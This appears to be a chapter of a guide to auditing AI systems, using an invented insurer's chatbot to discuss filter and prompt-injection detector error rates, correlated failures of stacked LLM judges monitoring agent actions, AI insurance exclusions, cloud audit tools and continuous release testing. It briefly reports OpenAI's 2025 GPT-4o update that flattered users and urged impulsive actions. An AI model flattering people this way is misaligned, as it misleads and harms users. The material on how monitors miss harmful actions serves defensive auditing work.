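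A filter's results on one kind of text may not hold for another. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested filters on 1,100 high-risk medical queries and 1,000 harmless clinical questions. ShieldGemma-2B missed 1.5% of the risky queries and blocked 5.3% of the harmless ones, while OpenAI's filter missed 54% of the risky queries and blocked 0.2% of the harmless ones. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a content moderation benchmark, ShieldGemma missed 50.2% of harmful items. An auditor should therefore give little weight to a supplier's figures until someone has tested the filter on the organisation's own traffic.

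Detecting prompt injection is a separate task. In tests by Waibl and colleagues, the specialised detector PIGuard caught 92.1% of injected instructions and wrongly flagged 0.3% of harmless text. No general-purpose model caught more than 69.2%, perhaps partly because the researchers had asked these models to look for harm rather than injection. Even PIGuard missed about one attack in 13, so the insurer would still need strict access rights.

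None of these tests shows whether a filter can spot an answer that states the wrong excess. That requires a detector of unsupported answers, and such detectors make many more mistakes. If the insurer's detector had the same error rates as the judge that Chen and colleagues tested, it would block 164 wrong answers a day and about 2,800 good ones.

Artificial test errors can hide this weakness. Chen and colleagues also trained a detector that scored 99.6% in a test where the errors came from a model told to hallucinate. The score is F1, which accounts for both missed errors and false alarms. On naturally occurring errors, similar detectors scored only 66% to 69%. An auditor should ask whether the wrong answers in a supplier's test occurred naturally or were produced deliberately.

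### When a filter is worth using

Suppose the insurer finds a much better filter that catches 60% of wrong answers and blocks 1% of good ones. Of the 10,000 daily answers, 200 are wrong and 9,800 are good.

Wrong answers left: 200 × (1 − 0.60) = 80

Good answers blocked: 9,800 × 0.01 = 98

The insurer's earlier estimate works out at $10 per wrong answer, so the filter reduces the loss from $2,000 to $800 a day. This $800 a day is the residual risk, the risk left after controls.

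If a member of staff takes over whenever the filter blocks an answer, the insurer has to handle 218 extra enquiries a day (120 where the answer was wrong and 98 where it was good). The filter saves customers $1,200 a day, so it is worth using if each enquiry costs less than about $5.50 to handle. However, the customers receive the savings while the insurer pays the staff, so a team that looked only at the insurer's accounts would reject the filter however little each enquiry cost.

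The trade-off changes if the insurer separates questions by subject. In the earlier example of unequal losses, half the wrong answers concerned cover and cost $34.20 each on average, while the other half concerned minor matters and cost $0.20 each. If half of all conversations concern cover, the break-even cost per enquiry is about $18.80 for those conversations and $0.11 for the rest. The insurer should filter answers about cover and let the others through.

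The trade-off also gets worse as the assistant improves. If the assistant gave only 50 wrong answers a day, the same filter would stop 30 of them and still block about 100 good ones.

The insurer could remove or rewrite the unsupported part of a reply instead of blocking it. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compared these methods on 916 answers that a detector had flagged. Deleting unsupported claims lowered the measured hallucination rate most, while rewriting them preserved more of the content. Because a team can lower this rate by deleting more, it also has to measure whether the remaining answer is useful. If the policy excess is deleted from a reply about a burst pipe, the reply may contain no errors but fail to answer the customer's question.

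### How certain the residual risk is

The estimate of $800 assumes that the filter catches cheap and expensive mistakes equally often. Suppose it catches 80% of wrong answers about minor matters and 40% of those about cover. It still catches 60% overall, but in the example with unequal losses the daily loss falls by only 40%, from $3,440 to $2,056. The insurer should therefore measure the share of mistakes the filter catches separately for each kind of question.

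The 60% is also an estimate. If the filter catches 120 of 200 known wrong answers in a test, the 95% interval runs from about 53% to 67%, which leaves between 66 and 94 wrong answers a day. To collect 200 real wrong answers at an error rate of 2%, people have to grade about 10,000 randomly chosen replies. Complaints and corrections by staff take less work to collect, but they leave out mistakes that nobody noticed, and the filter may miss the same ones.

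Even if the filter reliably removed 60% of errors, that would not be enough for the excess. If the assistant misstates the excess in 2% of the replies that mention it, the filter would reduce this to about 0.8%, still above the insurer's limit of 0.5%. Inserting the figure from a database would be better.

### Why layers do not simply multiply

Suppose the insurer adds a second filter that, used alone, also catches 60% of wrong answers and blocks 1% of good ones. It catches 60% of the 80 wrong answers that remain if the two filters make independent mistakes, but none if they miss the same cases.

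| How the filters' misses relate | Remaining 80 that the second filter catches | Wrong answers left |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 48 | 32 |
| Partly shared | 24 | 56 |
| Identical | 0 | 80 |

If the false alarms are independent, the number of good answers blocked rises from 98 to about 195. In the worst case, the insurer blocks twice as many good answers without stopping any more wrong ones.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this effect on 560 dangerous actions that an AI agent might propose, such as deleting a database. Two LLM judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their errors had been independent, about 1.1% of the actions would have got past both judges, but 5.2% did. Combining one of the judges with fixed text-matching rules worked much better. The rules alone missed 13.4% of the actions, but only 1.3% got past both the rules and the judge, close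 to the 1.4% expected from independent errors.

Developers had written some of the rules in response to actions in the test. On a separate collection from other sources, the rules missed 52.9% of the actions, even though no attacker was trying to evade them. The general lesson is still useful because rules and language models tend to fail for different reasons. Improving one layer may not improve the whole system. When Yang added more rules, the rule layer missed fewer actions, but the judges would have stopped all the additional actions it caught anyway.

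Adding more judges has a similar limit. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families classified how pairs of sentences relate. The number of independent votes that they are worth depends on *k*, the number of judges, and *r*, the average correlation between their errors:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items.

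Choosing a different kind of model helps somewhat. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product labels, found an average error correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. The insurer would probably gain more by adding a script that compares the excess with the policy database. To test any combination of layers, an auditor should run them all on the same wrong answers and count how many answers get past every layer.

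A second layer can instead check the first layer's alarms. *MAM-AI* (2026), a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, used a detector that caught almost every hallucination, but only 36% to 57% of its alarms were right. A second model then reread every flagged answer and discarded the false alarms. This blocks fewer good answers, but it cannot catch hallucinations that the first detector missed.

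### Insurance and supplier contracts

A company can also buy insurance against part of the loss. Traditional liability policies often covered AI losses because they did not mention AI, which is known as "silent AI" coverage. According to *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026), insurers are now reconsidering this coverage because a single faulty AI system can repeat a mistake thousands of times before anyone notices, and there is little history from which to price such losses.

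In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy forms for the US market, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, gives the example of a contractor who uses AI for one estimate on an otherwise conventional job. A later claim linked to that estimate could be excluded, even if AI played only a small part.

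By July 31, 2026, the insurance seller Trades Coverage had counted 4,078 state-level records of such exclusions, of which 2,369 were in force. These records are regulatory filings and do not show how many customers' policies contain the exclusion. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) quotes a lawyer who expects rapid adoption but notes that no leading court case has settled how to interpret the wording. Some British insurers are instead writing AI cover explicitly into their policies, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

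The invented insurer needs its own liability cover. A customer who loses $200 because of a wrong answer has suffered a purely financial loss, which usually falls under professional liability (also called errors and omissions) rather than general liability, so the insurer should check that policy first. The insurance company Berkley has introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for this type of cover, which, according to Insurance Journal, extends to content created or communicated using AI. The deductible also matters, because thousands of $200 losses may each fall below it unless the policy treats them as one event.

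Supplier contracts often transfer less risk than the deployer expects. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* warns that such contracts cap the supplier's liability at 12 months of fees. If the insurer pays $5,000 a month for its model, it could recover at most $60,000, compared with an expected loss of $292,000 a year even after filtering. It would probably recover nothing for an answer that accurately quoted its own outdated document.

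Insurance or a contract may compensate the insurer after a customer's floor has gone unrepaired, but neither makes the AI system's answers more accurate. The insurer also remains accountable to its regulator and may still lose the customer. Transferring risk therefore works best for rare, large losses that remain after other controls, and is a poor substitute for fixing frequent small errors.

### Closing a finding

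An audit finding stays open until someone has shown that the problem is fixed or someone with the necessary authority has accepted the remaining risk. COSO expects an organisation to assess a deficiency's severity, scope and root cause, set an action plan and timeline, and keep a remediation log with the owner's sign-off.

Suppose an auditor checks 300 of the assistant's replies and finds six that quote last year's wording by mistake. The digital team could delete the old file in a minute, but the fault would return with the next policy update. The root cause is that nobody is responsible for setting the dates between which a document applies. The auditor could record the finding like this.

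| Item | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Finding | Six of 300 replies quoted wording that did not apply |
| Root cause | Documents enter the store without dates of validity |
| Owner | The head of the digital team |
| Action | Require dates for every document, and make the search use them |
| Deadline | January 31; until then, staff answer questions about the affected policies |
| Retest | 598 new questions, with no reply quoting the wrong wording |
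| Acceptance | The claims director accepts a remaining error rate of up to 0.5% until June 30 |

Someone other than the person who made the fix should run the retest. It needs new questions, because a team can easily correct the six known replies without solving the wider problem. The sample-size formula gives 598 questions for a limit of 0.5%. The tester should also repeat the earlier accuracy tests, since a stricter search could leave out documents that customers need.

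If the retest fails, the finding stays open. The owner can try another fix or ask the claims director to accept a higher error rate. A recorded acceptance should state who decided, the expected loss and who bears it, why it was not reduced further, and an expiry date, because a temporary exception can easily become permanent without one. The acceptance should lapse early if the model, documents or permissions change enough to make the loss estimate unreliable.

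## Collecting audit evidence automatically

An auditor who wants to know whether a control worked from January to June needs evidence from the whole period. Employees traditionally gather it by taking screenshots of settings pages and exporting lists of users. This typically takes more than 100 hours per audit, according to *AI Trust OS* (Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues, 2026). Cloud companies sell tools that automate part of the work. These tools are good at checking settings but collect little evidence about whether a chatbot's answers are right.

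### How a cloud audit tool works

Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rent out computing power and AI models, each have a tool called Audit Manager. The steps below follow Google Cloud's version.

1. The user chooses a framework, which is a set of controls for a standard or a type of system.
2. The user sets the scope, which can be one project, a folder of projects or the whole organisation.
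3. The tool requests settings or logs from each service in scope through an API, an interface that lets programs exchange data.
4. It compares each value with the expected one.
5. It saves the value as evidence, along with the time and the command that retrieved it.
6. It reports whether each control passed.
7. It repeats the audit at regular intervals if the user has scheduled this.

Controls often require more than a tool can check. For example, a regulation may require an organisation to audit its cloud environment, but the tool only checks that audit logging is on. A pass shows that the logs exist, but somebody still has to read them.

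### One control, from rule to evidence record

Suppose the invented insurer keeps its 20,000 policy documents in a Google Cloud storage bucket, a container for files. One rule requires the bucket to use an encryption key managed by the customer, in this case the insurer. Google encrypts stored files anyway, but managing the key lets the insurer disable it and decide who can use it. The tool requests the bucket's settings, finds the field for the key and creates a record in Google Cloud's standard format.

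| Field | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Resource | The bucket "policy-documents" |
| Measured field | Default encryption key |
| Current value | "insurer-key-3" |
| Expected value | Any key that the insurer manages |
| Status | Compliant |
| Evidence timestamp | December 1, 2026, 02:00:14 UTC |
| Evidence link | A file with the bucket's settings and the command that retrieved them |

If the field were empty, the status would be "violation". If the request failed, for example because the tool lacked permission to inspect the bucket, the tool would skip the check. Some controls, such as a review of access to a system outside Google Cloud, need a person, so the tool marks them for manual review.

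A compliant record doesn't show that every document is encrypted with the chosen key, because this setting determines the key only for new files. Documents that the insurer uploaded before it chose the key keep their old encryption until somebody rewrites them, so an auditor concerned with those documents has to check the files directly.

The newer version of Google Cloud's report also contains a compliance score:

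score = compliant items ÷ all items × 100

Google's method divides the number of compliant controls by the total number of controls, including those the tool skipped. If 24 of 28 controls comply, one fails and the tool skips three, the score is 86%. Leaving out the skipped controls would raise it to 96%, so Google's method is more cautious. However, every control has the same weight, so a missing label lowers the score as much as a disabled security filter.

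### What Google and AWS still offer

In *Audit smarter* (June 25, 2025), product managers Khurana and Bhangale introduced Google Cloud's Recommended AI Controls framework. They wrote that organisations need a way to prove that their AI systems follow internal policies. Their example controls, none of which tests a model's answers, include scanning software for known vulnerabilities, restricting which cloud services staff can use, and blocking root access (full administrative control) on the machines where developers write and run code.

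Google Cloud retired this framework and its other older ones on June 30, 2026. Customers can no longer run audits with it, but they can still read their old reports. Its successor, Google Recommended AI Essentials – Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, is available to customers who buy the Premium or Enterprise version of Security Command Center, Google's security product, or who enable Assured Workloads, its product for regulated systems. The successor uses different controls, so a change in an organisation's results between 2025 and 2026 may be due to the new controls rather than a change in its security.

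The successor has 28 different controls, according to Google Cloud's *Assured Workloads frameworks*. Twelve of them require customer-managed encryption keys for datasets, models and other resources. Most of the others concern networks, logging and the security of developers' machines. Only one deals directly with prompts and answers, by checking that the customer has turned on Model Armor, Google's filter for harmful or malicious text.

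AWS's generative AI framework is broader, with 110 controls in eight groups covering accuracy, fairness, privacy, resilience, responsibility, safety, security and sustainability. AWS classes 72 of the controls as automated and 38 as manual in version 2, which it released on June 11, 2024. In version 1, it classed only 34 as fully automated and 18 as partially automated.

New customers can no longer use this framework either, because AWS closed Audit Manager to them on April 30, 2026. Existing customers can keep using it and start new assessments, but they cannot set it up in additional regions. AWS will fix faults but will not add frameworks or new versions of existing ones, so the generative AI framework will probably stay as it was in 2024.

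AWS recommends conformance packs instead, sets of rules in its AWS Config service. They collect evidence only about settings, while Audit Manager also collects activity logs, security findings and the results of other API requests. Reports from AWS Config may look tidier because every item has a compliance status, whereas Audit Manager also shows inconclusive evidence. AWS acknowledges that the packs are not a direct replacement, since no rule can verify that an organisation has documented its security policies. For such evidence, it refers customers to other companies' products, such as Vanta and Drata.

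The newer AWS products for AI also concentrate on security. AWS's *Security and Governance Best Practices for Amazon Bedrock* is a conformance pack that provides a baseline of security settings for Bedrock, the service through which AWS rents out models. thenote.app's *AWS Security Hub CSPM launches AI Security Best Practices standard* describes a standard with 31 automated checks in areas such as encryption, network isolation and authorisation.

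### Which controls concern the answers

The sample below combines controls from Google's current framework, AWS's *Generative AI adoption and compliance* and other AWS announcements. AWS gives encryption as an example of automatic collection and access reviews as an example of manual collection. The other classifications follow from the evidence each control requires.

| Control | Evidence | Subject |
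|---|---|---|
| Use customer-managed keys for datasets (Google) | Automatic | Security setting |
| Block root access on developers' machines (Google) | Automatic | Security setting |
| Turn on Model Armor (Google) | Automatic | Security setting that affects what the AI says |
| Encrypt stored training data (AWS) | Automatic | Security setting |
| Review users' access periodically (AWS) | Manual | Security routine |
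| Develop and follow ethical guidelines (AWS) | Manual | Management |
| Document steps taken to reduce bias in data (AWS) | Manual | Data used by the model |
| Review the model's accuracy periodically (AWS) | Mixed | What the AI says |

For the accuracy control, AWS explains that Audit Manager automatically retrieves a list of the customer's models. A person then has to upload proof that somebody reviewed each one. The control has no limit for errors, so the insurer could upload a review showing that 2% of answers were wrong and still have evidence of a review.

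AWS also suggests sending prepared prompts to a model and uploading its replies as manual evidence, for example to check whether the model discloses personal data. This is closer to a behaviour test, but the prompts bypass the insurer's system prompt, document store and access rights, where many failures start. AWS's sample script for automating such checks sends the word "Hello" and reports success if it receives any reply. The insurer would have to send its questions through the whole application and write its own code to check the answers.

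### Passing every check with wrong answers

Suppose the insurer's assistant passes all 28 of Google's controls, but last year's policy wording is still in the document store, encrypted with the right key. The assistant retrieves it and tells a customer the wrong excess. Model Armor lets the reply through because an outdated figure is neither harmful content nor an attack, and the insurer's compliance score stays at 100%.

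This limitation also matters for real systems. AWS's *Align and monitor your Amazon Bedrock powered insurance assistance chatbot* applies the AWS framework to an insurance claims chatbot much like the invented one. In its documentation, AWS warns that the framework's controls "aren't intended to verify" compliance with generative AI best practices and cannot guarantee that a customer will pass an audit. Yet it also tells customers that they can use the resulting report to show that their controls work as intended. That is reasonable for encryption, where the tool can inspect the control directly, but much less reasonable for accuracy, where the evidence may be a document that nobody has checked.

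Settings are still strong evidence for some of the insurer's limits. For example, checking that the assistant's account can read only the logged-in customer's records provides evidence that no number of test questions can. The standard frameworks are too general to include this rule, so the insurer would have to write it as a custom control.

### What makes machine-collected evidence trustworthy

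An auditor first needs to know whether the evidence is complete. The tool covers only the accounts and projects that somebody has put in scope, so the auditor should compare them with the organisation's inventory of AI systems. Technical limits can also leave gaps. AWS's framework finds customised models through a function that AWS supports in only two US regions. If a company runs such models in Frankfurt, the tool may collect no evidence about them, and the auditor could easily conclude that the company has no customised models.

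Automated evidence can also miss changes made between checks. Suppose the tool checks the insurer's storage bucket at 2 a.m. every night. An employee makes the bucket public at 9 a.m. and private again at 5 p.m. The insurer still passes every nightly check that year, although anyone could have read the files for eight hours. To judge whether a control worked throughout a period, an auditor needs a history of changes as well as the nightly checks. AWS Config can export such a history, including whether the resource was compliant after each change.

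Each record also needs its own timestamp, because a report dated today may contain evidence from last month. Google Cloud stores the collection time for each resource separately from the report time.

People whose work is being audited should not be able to change the evidence. Google Cloud saves it in a storage bucket that belongs to the customer, where an administrator could delete a failed result or replace it with a passing one. The customer can prevent this by locking the bucket's retention policy, which stops everyone from deleting or overwriting files until they reach a set age. The insurer should also not let the team that runs the assistant administer this bucket. These measures protect evidence only once it is in the bucket, so they do not help if somebody uploads a fabricated document.

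Finally, an auditor should be able to trace each result to its source. Google's evidence files contain the raw data and the command that retrieved it. The auditor can run the same command on a sample of resources and compare the results. This is a form of re-performance, the strongest of the PCAOB's four ways of testing a control.

The evidence also has to remain available after the tool is turned off. If a customer turns off Audit Manager, AWS keeps the evidence for two years from the date it was collected. For longer access, AWS suggests copying it to CloudTrail Lake, a searchable store of activity records, before turning the tool off. But a notice about service availability from AWS (2026) covers both CloudTrail Lake and Audit Manager, so a customer who needs the evidence for many years should also export a copy to its own storage.

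### Language models that read evidence

A program can check an encryption setting against a known value, but a written policy has no such value, and some organisations now use language models to read this kind of evidence. The models may also explain results from ordinary software. Google Cloud's newer reports include summaries written by its Gemini model. These summaries can help an auditor decide where to look first, but Google's documentation gives no error rate for them, so the auditor should base any finding on the underlying records.

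The Cloud Security Alliance uses a language model to grade cloud providers' assessments of their own security. Providers fill in the alliance's questionnaire and can publish their answers in its STAR registry, which customers consult when choosing a supplier. The grading service, Valid-AI-ted, launched in June 2025. It scores the answers against the alliance's guidance and gives feedback. A company that scores poorly can revise its answers and resubmit them.

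Such a service can make self-assessments more informative. A customer learns very little from "Yes, we encrypt data", and if the grader rejects that answer, the company may explain which data it encrypts and who holds the keys. But the model grades the company's description of its controls without inspecting the controls. If the insurer wrote that a trained handler reviews every claim before payment, the answer would be clear and specific even if the logs contained thousands of claims with no approval. Companies may also be tempted to respond to feedback by improving the wording and leaving the control as it is, because rewriting an answer takes much less work.

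To measure how accurate such a grader is, human auditors would have to assess the same answers after examining the records behind them. Suppose they find that 30 of 200 answers are false, and the model accepts all 170 true answers and 24 of the false ones. It then agrees with the auditors 88% of the time but misses 80% of the false answers. A customer who wants to rely on a grade from Valid-AI-ted or a similar service should ask for both figures. High agreement with experts who read only the text would show that the model can recognise a good answer, but not that it can tell whether the answer is true.

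### The AI Trust OS proposal

Bandara and colleagues propose a system that would collect evidence continuously and use a language model to write the reports. Programs with temporary, read-only access would check the settings of cloud services and mark each control as passed, failed or untested. One result could count towards several standards, so an organisation would not have to collect the same evidence twice. Another program would search the logs of AI monitoring tools for systems missing from the organisation's inventory. This could help find shadow AI, but only where developers have connected their application to one of those tools.

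The researchers tested the system once, on April 6, 2026, in a single company's workspace with eight connected services. They found a customised model that was in use but missing from the inventory, and an application that requested the "latest" version of a model, which meant the provider could change the model's behaviour without the company approving a new version. Checking for "latest" requests would suit the insurer well, because a program can do it and such requests are a common cause of drift.

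A single run cannot show whether continuous monitoring works over months, and the researchers acknowledge that results from one workspace may not apply to others. They had no independent list of the company's AI systems, so they could not tell how many the search missed. They did not compare the language model's report with a human auditor's, and none of their checks measured whether an AI system's answers were correct. The model predicted that the company's compliance score would rise from 61 to 84 out of 100 if it fixed the critical problems. Bandara and colleagues say this validates the forecasting feature, although nobody had yet fixed the problems to test the prediction.

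Some details of the test conflict with the design. The system is supposed to check settings without reading prompts or personal data, yet one check found 43 email addresses and 112 patterns resembling full names in the company's logs. The program probably had to read the logged text to find these. The design also has the language model write its reports only from controls that passed, which would leave out every failure. In the test, the model received the failures too, and an organisation that adopts the idea should also include them.

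The summary of results also contains an error that shows why auditors need the underlying records. The figures for the eight services add up to five critical findings, but the summary gives the total as four. The researchers' discussion of the critical findings leaves out the one from GitHub, a service for storing code. A board member who read only the total would not know that a finding was missing.

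The protection against tampering is limited. Each record carries a hash, a short code calculated from data so that any change to the data produces a different code. But Bandara and colleagues calculate it from only the record's ID, its pass or fail status, and the workspace's ID. In their sample record, three users had not set up a second login step. Somebody could change "three" to "zero", or alter the date, and the hash would still match. Somebody who changed the status could also calculate a new hash, because all three inputs are in the record. A safer design would calculate the hash from the whole record and sign it with a secret key that the people under audit cannot use.

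## Checking compliance at every release and change

Suppose an auditor examines the insurer's assistant in January and finds that 2% of its answers are wrong. In February, a document update raises this to 4%. The assistant now gives 200 more wrong answers a day, which cost customers $2,000 a day at the earlier estimate of $10 each. If nobody measures the error rate again until the next yearly audit, 330 days later, customers lose about $660,000. A weekly test that detected the problem would limit the loss to about $14,000 if the insurer acted at once.

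Continuous auditing means repeating automated checks on a schedule or after each change. The checks can block a new version before customers see it or trigger a new assessment of a system already in use.

### How systems change between audits

Document stores develop errors in ordinary use. *RAGStress* (2026), a benchmark for damaged document collections, lists data-entry mistakes, conflicting versions, scanning errors and outdated content. Adding correct documents can also change answers, and *Same Agent, Different Answers* (2026) warns that rebuilding a search index can do so even when the model and prompt stay the same. If 100 answers improve and 100 others get worse, the average score stays the same, so a team that checks only the average will miss the change.

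The software around the model changes too. In March and April 2026, Anthropic released three unrelated changes that made its coding assistant, Claude Code, work worse. Each affected different users at different times, and the complaints lasted six weeks, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that the interface through which other companies use the models was unaffected, so testing only the model would not have revealed the problems.

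Other faults start with the provider. Three infrastructure bugs degraded Claude's answers in August and early September 2025, and Anthropic admits in *A postmortem of three recent issues* that the first complaints were hard to tell from normal variation in feedback. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, note that routing errors affected up to 16% of requests, with no interface change visible to customers. They also cite a study in which the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. This measure is strict, since correct code fails if the model adds text around it, but that text would still break an application that runs the code automatically.

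### Tests that can block a release

Software companies commonly use a release pipeline, a program that tests every change and releases the new version only if it passes. Chishti and colleagues adapt this to rented models in four steps.

1. The deployer writes down what the application must do, with a limit for each requirement.
2. It groups test prompts by risk and runs each prompt several times.
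3. It compares each group's results with that group's limit.
4. If a group misses its limit, the pipeline blocks the update until somebody has fixed the problem and repeated the tests.

Separate limits stop an improvement in one area from hiding a decline in another. For example, a new model could make the insurer's assistant better at explaining flood cover but worse at stating the excess.

The researchers tried their method by hand on seven Claude models, using 25 programming prompts and running each three to five times. Some newer models failed formatting tasks that older ones had passed. One database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test, but the next day's version failed one. The researchers suspect the provider made an unannounced change, but chance could explain the failure equally well, since identical prompts also passed in one run and failed in another.

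Chance also causes false alarms. If a release must pass 20 independent tests and each wrongly fails a good version 2% of the time, the pipeline blocks about 33% of good versions (1 − 0.98²⁰). A frustrated team may then rerun the tests until they pass. But a bad version with a 30% chance of passing each run has a 66% chance of getting through within three tries, so the team should set the number of runs in advance.

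*RADE* (2026) offers a simple measure of how much a new version differs from the old one:

D = share of requests for which the two versions choose different outcomes

The outcomes are types of action, such as answering, refusing or passing the customer to a person. If the insurer sends 1,000 questions to both versions and the outcome changes for 50, D is 5%. If two runs of the old version differ on 20 questions, chance may account for about two of those five percentage points. The changes show the insurer which conversations to read, though a change is not necessarily a fault. The measure cannot detect a reply that now gives the excess as $500 instead of $250, because both versions answered the question. *RADE* therefore recommends scoring correctness separately and adding fresh questions to the fixed set.

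If the provider changes a system without telling the deployer, no release test runs, because the deployer has not released anything. The deployer therefore also has to run tests on a schedule, and needs a way to take a failing system out of use. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) includes a "quarantine" stage for this purpose in its design for continuous compliance monitoring.

Tests also cover only the failures somebody thought of. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic: it flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the standard test results had looked good and that users in a small trial had liked the update. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead.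 It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. The company has since committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when the evidence is only qualitative. At the insurer, a claims handler who thinks the new replies sound wrong should likewise be able to delay a release.

### Governance-as-Code

Paul and Nandy (2026) give the most detailed proposal for putting legal requirements into a release pipeline in *Governance-as-Code*. They turn the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, along with some related duties, into 43 criteria that a program can mark as passed or failed. The program stores each result with the article of the Act it concerns, so an auditor can look up all the evidence for a requirement such as human oversight.

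| Module | Criteria | When they run | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data lineage | 7 | Before release | The model's provider has published a summary of its training data |
| Risk registry | 8 | Before release | The documents are the same as at the last assessment |
| Robustness testing | 9 | At release | The system resists enough attacks |
| Output monitoring | 5 | At release | Answers do not depend on the user's implied demographics |
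| Oversight hooks | 7 | In use | Irreversible actions wait for a person's approval |
| Audit logging | 7 | In use | Nobody can alter the logs unnoticed |

The data criteria follow the Act's division of duties. A deployer has to document the data it controls, such as its retrieval documents and any examples it used to fine-tune the model (train it further). For the original model, it only checks that the provider's summary exists and that software can read it. An insurer that rents its model can realistically do this, but passing the check does not show that the summary is accurate.

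### What triggers a new assessment

The AI Act requires continuous risk management for high-risk systems, but it requires a new conformity assessment (the formal check that a system meets the Act's requirements) only after a "substantial modification". Paul and Nandy argue that new documents or prompts can change a system's behaviour considerably but do not clearly count as substantial modifications. Their framework monitors five signals.

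| Signal | How the framework detects it | Problem at the insurer (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Answers shift | Compares numerical representations of their meaning over 24 hours | A storm brings many flood questions, so the answers shift although nothing is broken |
| Documents change | Compares the files' hashes with those from the last assessment | Last year's wording goes out of date, but its file and hash stay the same |
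| Prompt changes | Checks the version history | The provider updates the model, and the same prompt now works differently |
| Fine-tuning changes | Checks for new adapters, small add-ons that adjust a model | The insurer rents its model and has no adapter to check |
| New abilities appear | Tests for them each month | The assistant gains an ability that nobody thought to test |

The response depends on the signal's tier. The first tier triggers an automatic robustness test within four hours, and the second adds a manual risk review within 48 hours. New abilities belong to the third tier and lead to a full reassessment.

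Even correcting a typing error changes a file's hash, so an organisation with 20,000 documents could trigger a reassessment every day. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) instead reruns its tests after "major" document updates, as well as after changes to the model, prompts or search ranking. Somebody then has to define "major", which for the insurer could include any change to an excess, an exclusion or the dates when a policy applies.

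The repeated test also has to suit the change. Paul and Nandy's robustness tests consist of attacks and deceptive questions. After a document update, the insurer's assistant might resist attacks as well as before but start quoting the wrong excess. To catch this, the insurer would have to add ordinary customer questions to the tests.

### Turning "appropriate" into a number

The Act requires an "appropriate" level of robustness without defining it. Paul and Nandy calculate the minimum pass rate from three numbers that the organisation has to declare and justify:

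minimum pass rate = max(floor, claimed baseline − tolerated loss)

The claimed baseline is the performance stated in the system's technical documentation, and the tolerated loss is how far performance may fall below it. The floor is the minimum performance required however low the baseline is, and it comes from a published benchmark or a harmonised standard. According to the European Parliament, the standards that could set a figure for robustness are still in development.

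Suppose the floor is 90%, the claimed baseline is 95% and the tolerated loss is two percentage points. The system must then resist at least 93% of attacks, because 95 − 2 is higher than 90.

| Floor | Claimed baseline | Tolerated loss | Minimum pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 2 points | 93% |
| 90% | 92% | 2 points | 90% |
| 90% | 95% | 5 points | 90% |
| 80% | 85% | 2 points | 83% |

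An organisation can make the test easier to pass by understating the system's performance in its documentation. If the system resists 95% of attacks but the documentation claims only 92%, the minimum falls from 93% to 90%. The system could then let through twice as many attacks as before and still pass. Setting a large tolerated loss also lowers the minimum, and a low floor allows it to fall further.

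Updating the baseline after every release would also weaken the rule. A system could fall from 95% to 93%, then to 91% and then to 90% without ever failing. The organisation should therefore keep the original baseline, ideally one measured by an independent tester. Recording all three numbers lets an auditor challenge each one, though it does not make them right.

The formula leaves out sampling error. With 200 test attacks and a required resistance rate of 93%, a system that truly resists 94% of attacks fails about 22% of the time, and one that truly resists 92% passes about 36% of the time. Using more test attacks would reduce both errors.

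### Testing for bias by changing only the user

The Act also requires organisations to examine data for possible biases. Bias in a chatbot's advice is hard to define because there is no single correct wording. Paul and Nandy repeat a request while changing one detail about the user, such as age, income, region or implied gender. For example, a tester could ask the insurer's assistant about a burst pipe as a 25-year-old and again as a 75-year-old.

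A program then measures eight features of each answer:

- how positive the advice is
- whether it stresses caution or opportunity
- how often it hedges
- how many direct instructions it gives
- its reading level
- how many claims it makes for its length
- how often it refuses or adds a disclaimer
- how many specific figures it offers

Statistical tests show whether any feature differs between groups by more than chance would explain. Eight independent tests at the usual 5% level would produce at least one false alarm about 34% of the time. The researchers therefore use Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence. The smallest *p*-value (the probability of a difference at least that large if only chance were at work) must be at most 0.05 ÷ 8, the next at most 0.05 ÷ 7, and so on until one fails. The system passes only if no feature differs significantly.

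Some differences are justified. A 70-year-old should get different retirement advice from a 25-year-old, and flood cover may depend on the region, so a person has to review each failure. The pass rule also depends heavily on sample size. A test with 20 questions will miss all but the largest differences, while one with 20,000 may flag trivial ones. The insurer should set a minimum number of questions and the largest difference it will accept. It would also need a separate accuracy test for each group, because counting the figures in an answer does not show whether they are right.

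### Results from two deployments

Paul and Nandy compared their framework with manual expert audits of two systems.

| | Advisory chatbot | Marketing text generator |
|---|---|---|
| Risk category under the AI Act | High | Limited |
| Daily volume | 12,000 questions | 3,500 texts |
| Manual findings that the framework reproduced | 8 of 8 | 4 of 4 |

The chatbot advised customers in a regulated field, using 84,000 documents. Its owner rebuilt the document collection three times in six weeks without a new assessment. Over this period, the hallucination rate on a fixed set of 500 questions rose from 3.2% to 7.1%. If these rates applied to all 12,000 daily questions, hallucinated answers would have risen from 384 to 852 a day.

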